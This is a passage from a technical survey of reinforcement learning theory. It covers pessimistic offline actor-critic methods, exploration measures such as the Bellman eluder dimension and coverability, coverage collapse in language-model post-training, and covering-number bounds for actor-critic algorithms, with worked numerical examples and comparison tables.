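Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, implement this for general function classes. For each policy in Π, their algorithm keeps the critics in F whose estimated Bellman error is below a threshold, and records the lowest starting value that any of them assigns. It returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The threshold is large enough that the true Q-function of each policy passes the test, so the recorded value never exceeds the true one. For discounted returns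 with values up to V, the loss against a covered comparator is at most of order

(V/(1 − γ)) √(C ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n).

The result assumes completeness because the test uses the subtraction that cancels the variance of the targets. It also requires searching over all policies and all critics that pass the test, and no efficient general method is known for this search.

Their C is the largest ratio, over critics in F, of the mean squared Bellman error on the comparator's path to that on the data. It can be smaller than a ratio of visits. Suppose the robot recorded its data between red walls and will work between blue ones. The ratio of visits is infinite. But if wall colour affects neither the critics nor the environment, the Bellman errors are the same in both settings and C is 1. A richer class can contain critics whose values depend on colour, which raises C towards the ratio of visits.

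### Adversarially trained actor critic

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm, ATAC, that can train neural networks. For the current policy π, the critic minimises

(average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the data) + β × (estimated Bellman error of f).

The first part is the advantage of the actor's choices over the recorded actions according to f. Minimising it gives a critic that is pessimistic about the actor relative to the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The second part keeps the critic consistent with the recorded rewards. The actor then multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of that action's critic value, and the theoretical version returns a random mixture of all the policies it produced.

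The bound contains the joint complexity of F and Π, ln(|F||Π|/δ) for finite classes and a log covering number otherwise. The loss against a comparator falls as the cube root of this complexity divided by n, multiplied by √C V/(1 − γ). We can recover the cube root by setting V = 1, writing ln N for the joint complexity and dropping constants:

1. The true Q-function of π has no Bellman error, so it competes with every other critic in the minimisation. A critic can beat it only if its gain in the first part, which is at most about 1, exceeds β times its Bellman error. The squared Bellman error is therefore at most about 1/β, and its root, 1/√β, enters the loss.
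2. The estimated Bellman error of the true Q-function isn't exactly zero. It fluctuates by about ln N/n, which adds β ln N/n to the loss.
3. The two contributions balance at β = (n/ln N)^(2/3), where both are (ln N/n)^(1/3).

With ln N = 150 and a million transitions, the cube root of ln N/n is 0.053, while the square root is 0.012. Reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data at the cube-root rate, compared with 100 times at the square-root rate. Cheng and colleagues note that the rate would worsen to n^(−1/5), as in the earlier regularised algorithm by Xie and colleagues, if the policy class Π were unrestricted and its complexity grew with the number of updates.

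ATAC also has a guarantee that requires neither completeness nor a coverage coefficient. When the comparator is the behaviour policy itself, the two Bellman terms in the identity cancel because they are averages over the same distribution. If Π contains the behaviour policy and F contains the Q-function of every policy in Π, the learned policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most order √(ln N/n) + β ln N/n, plus the actor's optimisation error. At β = 0 the algorithm does not use rewards and imitates the data. In robot-control experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that ATAC improved on the behaviour policy for most values of β. They found no improvement on datasets recorded from human operators, and suspected that Π contained no policy matching the humans.

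### Linear critics with a matching lower bound

There is a sharper result for linear critics, with coverage measured along feature directions. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) combines a linear critic with a log-linear actor. The critic fits its weights by least squares, working backwards from the last step, and can shift each step's weights by a limited amount to minimize the starting value. The allowed shift is larger in directions where the data contain less information.

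This form of pessimism keeps the critic linear. An explicit penalty for unfamiliar state-action pairs would enlarge the class of value functions, as the exploration bonus did in the earlier covering calculation. The actor's update adds the critic's weights to its own, so the actor stays log-linear.

For values up to 1 and p features per step, the loss against a comparator π is at most

2 Σ_h α_h ‖φ̄_h‖ + (approximation error) + 4H √(ln(number of actions)/K),

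where K is the number of actor updates and α_h is about √p when the class fits exactly. The vector φ̄_h is the average feature vector that π encounters at step h, and the norm is smaller in directions with more data. Suppose each state-action pair activates one of ten features and π always activates the third. If 99 recorded transitions at that step activate it, the norm is 1/√(99 + 1) = 0.1. If none do, it is 1. The norm generally falls as n^(−1/2) when more data arrive from a fixed source.

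The bound holds simultaneously for every comparator, including policies outside Π, so it is useful even when the data cover only a nearly optimal policy and not the optimal one. Zanette and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the coverage term by more than logarithmic factors over the whole family of linear problems once n is at least 2p³H³, which is two million transitions for p = H = 10.

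Their completeness condition requires the Bellman operator of any actor in the class to map a linear critic to an approximately linear function. This is weaker than assuming linear rewards and low-rank transitions, and stronger than assuming that every policy's Q-function is linear. Under that last assumption, a planner with a simulator doesn't need exponentially many samples, as the previous section explained, but a learner with a fixed batch still can.

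### Recovering the faster rate

The performance identity contains averages of Bellman errors, whereas ATAC penalises their squares. A critic with errors of +1 and −1 equally often has an average error of zero and a root-mean-square error of 1. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty by

the largest value, over w in a class W, of | average of w(s, a)(f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)) |.

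Each w in W reweights the data. If W contains the ratio of the comparator's visit frequencies to those in the data, weighting by that ratio turns the average over the data into an average over the comparator's visits. The constant function w = 1 leaves the average over the data unchanged. The penalty is linear in the sampled next value, so there is no double-sampling bias to subtract, and the proof doesn't need completeness. The loss falls as √(ln(|F||Π||W|/δ)/n). However, the method needs the third class W, which must contain the right ratio and whose size enters the logarithm.

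Zhu and colleagues also construct a task where completeness holds but ATAC, with its recommended β, still has a loss of order n^(−1/3) with constant probability. The slower rate therefore comes from the algorithm rather than the proof.

Their coverage coefficient averages the ratio of visits instead of taking its maximum. Suppose the second of two actions appears once in 10,000 decisions in the data, and the comparator takes it once in 100. The largest ratio is 100, but the comparator rarely takes that action, so the average ratio over its decisions is 1.98. The factor in the bound is the square root of this average, 1.41.

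In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues simplified W to all functions between 0 and a constant, and used the new penalty together with the squared one because this worked better. Wei and colleagues extended the approach to tasks with a safety constraint by adding a second critic for costs. They kept the n^(−1/2) rate with coverage of a single policy.

| Method | What the data must cover | Main assumption beyond realizability | Loss shrinks as |
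|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted iteration (Chen and Jiang) | Every policy | Completeness | n^(−1/2) |
| Search over consistent critics (Xie and colleagues) | The comparator | Completeness | n^(−1/2), no efficient algorithm |
| ATAC (Cheng and colleagues) | The comparator | Completeness | n^(−1/3) |
| Linear actor-critic (Zanette and colleagues) | The comparator's average features | Completeness for linear critics | n^(−1/2) |
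| Weighted Bellman errors (Zhu and colleagues) | The comparator, on average | A class containing the comparator's ratio | n^(−1/2) |

### Exploration and the number of surprises

An online learner collects its own data, so no fixed coefficient C describes that data. The number of samples the learner needs depends on how often a critic that fits all earlier data can still be wrong about the states the learner's policy visits next.

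The eluder dimension measures this for a function class. A new point is ε-independent of earlier points if two functions in the class differ by more than ε at the new point, even though the root of their summed squared differences on the earlier points is at most ε. The dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which each point is ε′-independent of its predecessors, for a single ε′ ≥ ε. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, apply the same idea to the Bellman errors of the critics, and replace single points with the distributions of state-action pairs that policies generate. The Bellman eluder dimension d is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which, for each distribution, some critic has a small average Bellman error on all the earlier ones and a large one on that distribution.

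The GOLF algorithm is optimistic. It keeps every critic whose squared loss is within β of the best fit to its targets, follows the greedy policy of the kept critic with the highest starting value, and adds the new episode to the data. Because Q* stays in the set with high probability, the chosen starting value is at least the optimal return. By the first identity in this section, the regret of an episode is then at most the sum of the chosen critic's Bellman errors along its own path. Each chosen critic has small errors on all earlier paths, so d limits how often one can have a large error on its new path. If returns are at most 1 and realizability and completeness hold, the regret over T episodes is of order H√(dTβ), where β is about ln N(1/T). Finding an ε-optimal policy takes about H²d ln N/ε² episodes, so the exploration factor d multiplies the log covering number.

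In two simple cases, d and ln N are of similar size:

- **Table.** If the critic stores a separate number for each of the corridor's ten state-action pairs at a step, the eluder dimension is 10. Data about one pair carry no information about another, but a pair that has already appeared cannot cause a second surprise. The log covering number is 10 ln(1/(2ρ)) for values between 0 and 1.
- **Linear critic.** With p features, p observations in independent directions determine the weights, so the dimension is about p, with a logarithmic factor for approximate agreement. The log covering number is also about p times a logarithm, so their product grows as p².

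### A small class that is expensive to explore

Now suppose the robot must enter a six-digit code on a keypad and gets reward 1 for the right code and 0 otherwise. The critic class has one function for each of the million possible codes, which predicts 1 for that code and 0 for the rest. The class contains the true value function, and its log covering number is only 13.8.

By the calculation in the first section, 876 random tries are enough to measure the average error of all million critics to within 0.1. But this doesn't help find the correct code, because each wrong critic differs from the true one on only two codes in a million, so its average error under random tries is negligible. The eluder dimension is 999,999, since each failed code rules out only one critic. Finding the correct code takes about 500,000 tries on average, and no method of choosing them can do better.

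A rare reward doesn't by itself mean that exploration takes many episodes. Suppose the robot must pass 20 doors, each with two handles, and a wrong handle leads to a dead end that the robot can recognise. Random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. An optimistic tabular learner repeats the handles that worked and tries an unknown one at the next door. Each failure reveals the right handle at one more door, so the learner fails at most 20 times.

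### Coverability and the sequential extrapolation coefficient

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) connects exploration to the coefficients for fixed data. Coverability is the smallest all-policy concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of the environment. It equals the sum over state-action pairs of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair, taken at the step where this sum is largest. At step 5 in the corridor, the highest probabilities for the five cells are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. With two actions per cell, the sum is 8.2, compared with a coefficient of 32 for the random robot's data. For a table, coverability never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, and for the keypad it is a million.

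GOLF's regret is provably of order H√(C_cov T ln|F|), up to logarithmic factors, where C_cov is the coverability. The algorithm doesn't have to find the distribution that best covers all policies. Coverability stays the same if the robot sees camera pictures instead of cell numbers, provided each picture identifies its cell, or if a television plays in the background. But the proof requires completeness, which a class of critics on pictures may not satisfy.

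Single-policy coverage gives no such guarantee. In every environment, the distribution of the optimal policy's visits covers that policy with a coefficient of 1. For the keypad, this distribution comes from always entering the right code, so its existence doesn't help a learner that has to find that code.

The Bellman eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large in environments with irrelevant background noise, even when coverability is small. Xie and colleagues therefore define the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which is the largest value that

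Σ_t (E_{π_t}[b_t])² / max(1, Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[b_t²])

can take over all sequences of policies π_t and Bellman errors b_t from the class. Each term compares the error on the new path with the total squared error on the earlier ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the coefficient is no larger than either coverability or the Bellman eluder dimension, and it can replace them in the regret bound.

For a table with errors of at most 1, if each policy visits a single pair at a given step, the first visit to a pair contributes at most 1, and a visit after k earlier ones contributes at most 1/k. If each of the corridor's ten pairs gets 1,000 visits, the total is at most 10 × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/999), or about 85. For errors that are linear in p features, the corresponding sum is about p ln T, because each large contribution adds information in a direction where the data had little.

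### Coverage by a pretrained language model

In language-model post-training, developers use rewards to improve a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. If we treat a prompt as a state and the whole response as one action, this is a one-step task in which the model itself is the actor. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the coverage of the original, or base, model by

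C_base = the average over prompts of 1/(probability that the base model gives a best response).

If one in six of the base model's responses to every prompt is best, C_base = 6. Drawing about C_base/ε responses per prompt, up to a logarithmic factor, and keeping the one with the highest reward finds a best response with probability at least 1 − ε. Policy optimisation samples from a model that changes during training, so good initial coverage may not last.

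Huang and colleagues call this loss "coverage collapse", and a small example shows how it starts. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.95 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.865. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, changes each response's softmax score in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average. These products are 0.027, 0.060 and −0.087. The second-best response's score rises more than twice as fast as the best one's, so the best response becomes less likely even as the average reward goes up.

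Their theorem shows that for any small ε, there is a task with one prompt and C_base ≤ 6 in which the best response's probability becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε during training. The gradient is proportional to that probability, so learning almost stops, and the number of steps needed is also exponential in 1/√ε. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, so neither sampling error nor a small policy class is the cause. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent it, since the penalty must be weak to allow much improvement.

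Their remedy is to update the reference model each round, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest model instead of the base model. With exact optimisation and penalty strength 1/η, every round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, with η = 1, the probability of the best response rises relative to that of the second-best in every round and reaches 0.85 after 60 rounds. In general, the loss after t rounds is at most ln(C_base)/(ηt).

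With samples, each round has to approximate its target closely enough that errors don't accumulate. For a simplified version of PPO, a widely used post-training algorithm, the theorem gives a total number of samples of order

C_base R³ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/ε³,

up to logarithmic factors, where R is the largest reward. The ε³ has a simple origin. Reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε rounds, and each round needs a precision of order ε²/C_base, for which it uses about C_base ln|Π|/ε² samples. The result assumes that Π contains every round's target and that the optimiser solves each round almost exactly. For infinite classes, a log covering number can replace ln|Π|. If the base model gives a best response only once in 10,000 attempts, the bound is 10,000 times as large as with perfect coverage, however small Π is.

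### Which optimum a theorem promises

The quantity that a theorem bounds shows what it guarantees.

| Quantity below ε | Guarantee | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| J(π*) − J(π̂), with π* optimal in the environment | An ε-optimal policy | GOLF; post-training with reference resets |
| J(π) − J(π̂), for every π in Π that meets a coverage condition | Nearly as good as the best covered policy in the class | ATAC; the weighted version by Zhu and colleagues |
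| The squared length of the gradient of J | Near a stationary point, where small parameter changes barely affect the return | Most analyses of actor-critic updates with step sizes |

The middle guarantee implies the first only if Π contains a nearly optimal policy and the data cover it.

Stationary-point theorems apply to the actual sequence of gradient updates, as Konda and Tsitsiklis's analysis did, but with a finite number of samples. Wu and co-workers showed in 2020 that an actor-critic algorithm whose critic learns faster than its actor needs about ε^(−2.5) transitions to bring the squared gradient norm below ε. Later analyses reduced this to about ε^(−2), including when both learn at comparable speeds.

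These results assume a linear critic and, like the single-trajectory analysis in the previous section, a process that mixes quickly. The proofs don't need a covering number, because the algorithm doesn't select a critic by comparing the fit of many candidates on the same data. Instead, they track the distance between the critic's weights and the best weights for the current policy, and show that updating on each new transition reduces this distance, on average, faster than the slowly changing actor increases it. Any error in the best linear critic remains in the bound.

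An ε in these theorems isn't comparable to an ε in a bound on lost reward. Suppose a model chooses between the two best responses from the post-training example, with rewards 1 and 0.95, and gives the better one with probability one in a million. The squared gradient norm is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the model easily qualifies as an approximate stationary point, but it still loses 0.05 of reward on nearly every prompt.

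## Accounting for an actor that changes with the data

The covering arguments so far assumed that the actor comes from a policy class Π of fixed size. In many of the algorithms that theorists analyse, the actor is instead computed from all the critics learned so far, so the set of possible policies grows with each new critic. Those critics depend on the same transitions that the next regression reuses, so a proof that covers the regression targets must also cover this growing set.

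### Greedy learners only need to cover the critic

A learner without a separate actor, such as GOLF, takes the action with the highest critic value. Its targets contain the maximum of f(s′, a) over actions, and for any two critics f and g

|maxₐ f(s, a) − maxₐ g(s, a)| ≤ maxₐ |f(s, a) − g(s, a)|.

If two critics f and g differ by at most Δ at every state and action, their maximum values over actions differ by at most Δ at every state. Let a be the best action under f at a given state. The value of a under g is at most Δ lower than under f, and the maximum of g is at least that value. The same argument works with f and g exchanged. Taking the maximum over actions of each critic in a cover at radius Δ therefore gives a cover of the state values at the same radius. Ten-feature linear critics have a log covering number of 53 at radius 0.1, so the log covering number of their state values at that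 radius is at most 53.

A small change in the critic f can switch the greedy policy from one action to another. If two actions have values 1.00 and 1.01, a change of 0.02 is enough. But the maximum changes by at most 0.02, and the regression uses only the maximum. With a softmax actor, the target is an average of f weighted by probabilities computed from other critics. The current f does not determine those probabilities, so the proof has to account for them separately.

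### An actor built from every past critic

The natural policy gradient is a standard actor update. For softmax policies it has the same form as ATAC's update:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η f_t(s, a)),

where η is the step size and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If π₁ chooses uniformly, unrolling the update gives

π_{T+1}(a|s) ∝ exp(η [f₁(s, a) + f₂(s, a) + … + f_T(s, a)]).

Suppose every critic gives the correct values at step 8 in cell 4 of the corridor, which are 1.89 for "right" and 0.09 for "left". With η = 0.1, the actor goes right there with probability 0.54 after one update and 0.86 after ten.

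The sum causes no problem when the critics are plain linear functions, because adding the functions adds their weight vectors and the actor still has p weights. But most analyses clip critics to between 0 and H, and a sum of clipped linear functions is no longer linear. For example, if the state is a single number x, the clipped critics max(0, x − 0.3) and max(0, x − 0.7) add up to a function with two bends. A hundred such critics can produce a hundred bends, so no fixed number of weights describes every possible sum.

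Tan and colleagues define the condition that avoids this. A class is closed under truncated sums if the average of any number of its clipped members is also a member. Tables satisfy it, because the average of several tables is a table. Linear critics fail it because of the clipping. Random forests and neural networks of a fixed size also fail it, because averaging two forests of 500 trees gives a forest of 1,000, and averaging two networks gives a network made of both.

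### The product bound

*A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhong and Zhang, 2023) bounded the size of this class of actors. Suppose the actor combines l critics and we want to cover the state values at radius ρ.

1. As in the earlier product argument, the actor's action probabilities must be within a total of ρ/(2H) of a cover member's.
2. If two sets of scores differ by at most x, the ratio of the resulting softmax probabilities is at most e^(2x), since both the exponential and the normalising sum change by a factor of at most e^x. A standard inequality (Pinsker's) then bounds the total change in probability by 2√x, so the scores must be within ρ²/(16H²).
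3. The score is η times a sum of l critics, so it is enough to approximate each critic to within ρ²/(16ηlH²).
4. Each critic has its own nearest cover member, so the number of combinations is the product of the l covering numbers.

Taking logarithms gives

ln N_Π(ρ/(2H)) ≤ l × ln N_F(ρ²/(16ηlH²)).

The softmax inequality from the earlier section on covering numbers bounds the change by 2x, which is tighter than step 2. Using it would change the radius in step 3 to ρ/(4ηlH), but the factor l would remain because the radius enters only through a logarithm.

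Tan and colleagues tightened this count by observing that a critic used for many actor steps appears in the sum many times but needs only one cover. The multiplier is therefore the number of critic updates, and further actor steps affect only the radius. For example, an actor that takes 10,000 steps with 50 different critics needs 50 covers.

For example, with ten-feature linear critics whose weight vectors have length at most 10, two actions, H = 10, 10,000 episodes and a covering radius of 1/10,000, the standard analysis prescribes a step size of about 0.0008. Each critic then adds about 180 to the bound on the log covering number under the tighter softmax inequality and about 310 under the looser one. At 200 per critic and one new critic per episode, the bound for the actor's class is 2 million.

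This number enters the confidence width β, which is proportional to the log covering number. Leaving out factors of H and d, the regret bound is √(βT). If β stayed at 200, the bound for 10,000 episodes would be about 1,400, or 0.14 per episode. With β = 200T, the bound is √(200T²), which is about 14T, or 14 per episode. No algorithm can lose more than H = 10 per episode, so the bound is vacuous for any number of episodes.

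Tan and colleagues show this with their algorithm DOUHUA, which adapts GOLF to a softmax actor and evaluates the current policy at every episode. Its regret bound has the usual √T form, but β depends on the growing policy class, so the bound is useful only for classes closed under truncated sums. The changing actor also requires a stronger completeness assumption, because the auxiliary class must contain the result of applying the Bellman operators of T different policies one after another. Such a class is generally far larger than the set of images under a single operator.

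The product is only an upper bound. Successive critics fit nearly the same data and may be almost identical, and a proof could treat critics as one when their differences barely affect the actor. Tan and colleagues point out that merging critics this way could reduce the bound substantially, and that the effective complexity of averaged networks or forests may grow slowly, but neither observation gives a general guarantee.

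### Why covering the action probabilities directly fails

Tan and colleagues' lemma takes the smaller of the product and a second bound that depends only on the action space. The reasoning for the second bound is that a probability distribution over |A| actions has about |A| free parameters, so a cover of such distributions doesn't grow with the number of updates. If this reasoning were correct, an actor with two actions would add almost nothing to the log covering number.

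But a policy has one action distribution per state, and the lemma's proof measures the distance between two policies by their largest difference over all states. Consider a task with 1,000 states, two actions and tabular critics. A critic can assign value 10 to either action and 0 to the other, independently in each state. After 10,000 updates with such a critic and the step size above, the scores differ by 83, so the softmax actor is nearly deterministic. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such actors, and any two choose different actions in at least one state, so no cover member can be close to both. The log covering number is therefore at least 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693.

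At a single state, ten distributions are enough for a cover of radius 0.1, which gives a log covering number of 2.3. The proof in the paper covers only this one-state case. Extending it to all 1,000 states gives 2,300, which is a valid bound but grows in proportion to the number of states, so it would be useless for a robot with a camera. The main theorem of Tan and colleagues, described below, doesn't depend on this alternative.

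### Collecting fresh data

An algorithm that collects a fresh batch for each regression, as described earlier, doesn't have to cover the actor. Liu, Weisz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient*, therefore throw away old data at regular intervals. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and divide them into H groups, one for each step of the episode.
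2. Working backwards from the last step, fit an optimistic critic for the current policy, using only the group assigned to each step.
3. Update the actor with the natural policy gradient.
4. After m updates on the same episodes, discard them and return to step 1.

At the end the algorithm returns one of its policies at random. With m = 1 it is purely on-policy.

The standard analysis of the softmax update bounds the actor's average loss after K updates by about H ln|A|/(ηK) + ηH³. Both terms are of order ε when η = ε/H³ and K = H⁴ ln|A|/ε². With N episodes per batch, the critic overestimates the starting value by about √(L/N), where L measures the complexity of the critic class, so each batch needs about L/ε² episodes. Multiplying this by the number of updates gives a total of LH⁴/ε⁴ episodes, up to logarithms. L is p²H³ for linear critics with p features, and H³ times the eluder dimension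 times ln|F| for a general critic class F.

Reusing each batch for m updates divides this total by m. The actor's rate of change limits m. One update changes any action's probability by a factor of at most e^(ηH), so m updates change the probability of an H-step episode by a factor of at most e^(ηmH²). If m ≤ 1/(ηH²), that factor is at most e, about 2.7, and the old episodes still represent the current actor's behavior. With η = ε/H³, the limit is H/ε updates, which reduces the total to LH³/ε³.

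After the first update on a batch, the actor depends on that batch. Tan and colleagues object that the analysis ignores the resulting growth of the policy class, and they suspect that the true rate is closer to ε⁻⁴. Dividing the batch into groups seems to answer this objection. The actor at step 7 depends on past critics for step 7. From the current batch, those critics used only the groups for steps 7 to 10. The regression for step 6 uses a different group, so its targets are independent of its data and need no cover, even after several updates.

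Avoiding the cover also lets Liu and colleagues use an exploration bonus for linear critics that is smaller by a factor of √p than in earlier work, which gives a sample size proportional to p² instead of p³. But for general classes they assume that applying the Bellman operator to any state-value function gives a member of F. This is much stronger than ordinary completeness, which only concerns value functions derived from F. The assumption holds for tabular MDPs and for linear MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

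### Updating in batches

Zhong and Zhang keep all the data and instead limit the number of critics in the sum. They divide the T episodes into batches of B episodes and update the critic and the actor only at the start of each batch, so the sum contains at most T/B critics.

Larger batches make the cover smaller but leave the actor fewer chances to improve. With T/B updates, the actor's optimisation error adds about √(BT) to the regret. The critic's error adds about √(βT), which is about T/√B because β is proportional to T/B. The two are equal at B = √T, where the regret is of order T^(3/4), so finding an ε-optimal policy takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes. With p features the best batch size is √(p³T), so a million episodes with ten features would be split into only about 32 batches.

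Their theorem holds only for linear MDPs, where greedy learners already achieve regret of order √T. But it also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, provided the learner sees the full reward function after each episode. Batching creates a problem here because an adversary could set the rewards to zero in the first episode of every batch, and a critic that used only that episode's reward function would learn nothing about the others. Zhong and Zhang therefore use the average reward function of the previous batch, and show that the policy changes slowly enough between batches that the delay adds little regret.

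### Keeping the sum linear

In linear MDPs, the actor's policy class grows because of clipping and the exploration bonus. Two groups found ways around both in 2024. According to Tan and colleagues, Sherman and co-workers begin with reward-free exploration, which gives the critic enough data to keep its estimates in range without clipping. Cassel and Rosenberg get the same effect by shrinking the features. Both groups update the bonus function rarely.

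The unclipped linear parts of all the critics then add up to one weight vector, and the sum contains only a few different bonus functions. So the actor's log covering number no longer grows in proportion to the number of critic updates, and both methods reach regret of order √T. Neither method carries over directly to a neural critic, because a sum of networks is not a network of the same size, even without clipping.

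### NORA

With general critic classes, greedy learners can make very few critic updates by updating only when the critic's Bellman error on the data grows large. Tan and colleagues explain why this rule fails if the critic estimates the value of the current policy. That policy changes every episode, so the Bellman error grows even when the new data are unsurprising, and the rule triggers many more updates. The critic is also only guaranteed to be optimistic for the policy it last evaluated, so using it for later policies can add a constant amount of regret per episode.

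Their algorithm NORA (short for "no-regret optimistic rare-switching actor-critic") aims the critic at Q*, which doesn't move. It starts with a uniform actor and then does the following in each episode:

1. For every state and action, take the highest value that any critic in the current confidence set assigns. This is the optimistic critic f.
2. Run the actor for one episode and add the transitions to the data.
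3. Compute the squared loss of f on all the data, using targets that contain the maximum over next actions. Compare it with the lowest loss that any critic in F achieves on the same targets.
4. If the loss of f is higher by 5H²β or more at any step of the episode, rebuild the confidence set from all critics within H²β of the best fit, and reset the actor to uniform.
5. Update the actor with the natural policy gradient, using f.

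The targets in step 3 don't contain the actor. The actor affects which transitions the learner collects, but β only has to cover the critics and their images under the Bellman operator, as for a greedy learner. The regret has an extra term because the targets use the greedy action while the agent follows the actor. The proof has to show that the actor gets close to the greedy policy of the current critic.

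This is why rare updates matter. Between two rebuilds, the critic must accumulate a squared Bellman error of at least about 2H²β on the new data. The Bellman eluder dimension d limits the total that can accumulate at one step of the episode to order dH²β ln T. Dividing this limit by 2H²β gives at most order d ln T rebuilds for each step, and dH ln T across all H steps.

While the critic stays fixed for n episodes, the actor's total loss relative to the greedy policy is at most about ηH³n/2 + (H/η) ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the actor gives the greedy action at the start. A reset makes q equal to 1/|A|, so the logarithm is small, but without a reset q can be tiny. Suppose η = 0.003, about the step size in the theorem for d = 10, H = 10, two actions and a million episodes. If one critic's value for "left" is 1 higher than for "right" for 5,000 episodes, the odds in favour of "left"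 reach 3 million to one. If the next critic's value for "right" is 1 higher, the actor needs another 5,000 episodes to return to even odds. After a reset to uniform, it would reach odds of 19 to one in favour of "right" in about 1,000 episodes.

Adding up the losses over all the rebuilds and choosing the best η gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

√(dH⁵T ln T ln|A|) + dH³ ln T + √(βH⁴T × SEC),

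where SEC is the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which is at most of order d ln T. The number of episodes for an ε-optimal policy is therefore of order dH⁵ ln|A|/ε² + dH⁴ ln|F|/ε², up to logarithms. This settled an open question, since no earlier actor-critic method had achieved 1/ε² for general critic classes when the learner has to explore.

The second term is the same as GOLF's, after adjusting for returns between 0 and H. The first term comes from having an actor, and it is modest. Six motor commands with 100 settings each give 10¹² actions, but ln|A| is only 27.6. The theorem therefore shows that using a softmax actor instead of acting greedily adds little to the bound, but it gives no reason to prefer the softmax actor.

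The dH ln T rebuilds are few relative to the number of episodes only in long runs. With d = H = 10 and constants dropped, 10,000 episodes would include 921 rebuilds, so the actor would be reset every 11 episodes and stay close to uniform. A million episodes would include 1,382, or one reset every 724 episodes. Tan and colleagues also mention rare environments in which d grows like √T while the SEC stays constant. The number of rebuilds still depends on d, so the regret bound there would grow as T^(3/4).

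In step 1, NORA builds its optimistic critic by taking a separate maximum for every state and action, so the critic need not belong to F, whereas GOLF chooses one member of F. For linear critics, the result is a linear function plus a bonus, and the log covering number of such functions is of order p² instead of p. It therefore seems safest to take F in the theorem's ln|F| to be a class that contains these maxima. For a linear MDP, this gives (pH⁵ + p³H⁴)/ε², the same rate as in Cassel and Rosenberg.

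### Giving the actor a fixed number of weights

All these methods keep the actor as a sum of past critics. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* replaces the sum with a log-linear actor after every update. The natural policy gradient would set the new scores to the old scores plus η times the critic. The algorithm uses ordinary regression to find the weights θ whose scores x(s, a)·θ best match these new scores on a chosen set of state-action pairs.

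The number of weights therefore stays fixed. In the earlier calculation for ten features and 10,000 episodes, the actor's term was 184, compared with 2 million for the product bound. The algorithm needs about 1/ε² episodes when it reuses old data and about 1/ε⁴ when it collects fresh data for each policy.

In exchange, each regression can introduce an error. If the features cannot represent the clipped critic plus the old scores, the actor differs from the one in the standard analysis, and the differences add up over the updates. A richer set of features reduces this error but increases the actor's log covering number. The product bound avoids this trade-off because the sum represents the update exactly.

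A fixed set of weights also lets the actor choose actions with less computation and memory. Computing one action from a sum of 10,000 neural critics with 72,193 parameters each would require storing and computing with 722 million parameters. Deep actor-critic programs normally train a single actor network instead, so their policy class has a fixed size too. For the network in the earlier sections, the log covering number is large, about 1.5 million at a moderate radius, but it doesn't grow with the number of updates.

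### Comparing the rates

The table omits constants and all logarithms except ln|F|, which stands for the log covering number if F is infinite. The last column uses p = d = H = 10, ln|F| = 100 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the maximum return of 10.

| Method | Critic class | Episodes for an ε-optimal policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data for each update (Liu and colleagues) | Linear MDP | p²H⁷/ε⁴ | 10⁹ |
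| Fresh data every H/ε updates (Liu and colleagues) | Linear MDP | p²H⁶/ε³ | 10⁸ |
| Fresh data every H/ε updates (Liu and colleagues) | General | dH⁶ ln\|F\|/ε³ | 10⁹ |
| Batched updates (Zhong and Zhang) | Linear MDP | p³H⁸/ε⁴ + p⁵H⁴/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| Reward-free warm-up (Sherman and co-workers) | Linear MDP | p⁴H⁷/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| Feature shrinking (Cassel and Rosenberg) | Linear MDP | (pH⁵ + p³H⁴)/ε² | 10⁷ |
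| NORA (Tan and colleagues) | General | (dH⁵ + dH⁴ ln\|F\|)/ε² | 10⁷ |

The power of ε does not reliably show which bound is smaller at a realistic accuracy. The warm-up method's bound has the best possible dependence on ε, but in the example it is a thousand times larger than the bound for the method that collects fresh data every H/ε updates. The warm-up bound is smaller only when ε is below 1/(p²H), which is 0.001 in the example, or a ten-thousandth of the maximum return.

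### What remains hard to compute

NORA's guarantee bounds the number of episodes but not the computing time. Step 1 asks for the highest value of f(s, a) among all critics whose loss is close to the minimum. For linear critics, a formula gives this as the fitted value plus a bonus. A neural critic requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each state and action, over all the network's weights and with a constraint that involves the entire dataset. Even checking the constraint requires fitting another network to the same targets. Tan and colleagues describe their algorithm as "generally computationally inefficient". They suggest practical substitutes, such as bonuses based on how often the agent has visited a state, or randomised value functions, but the theorem doesn't cover those.

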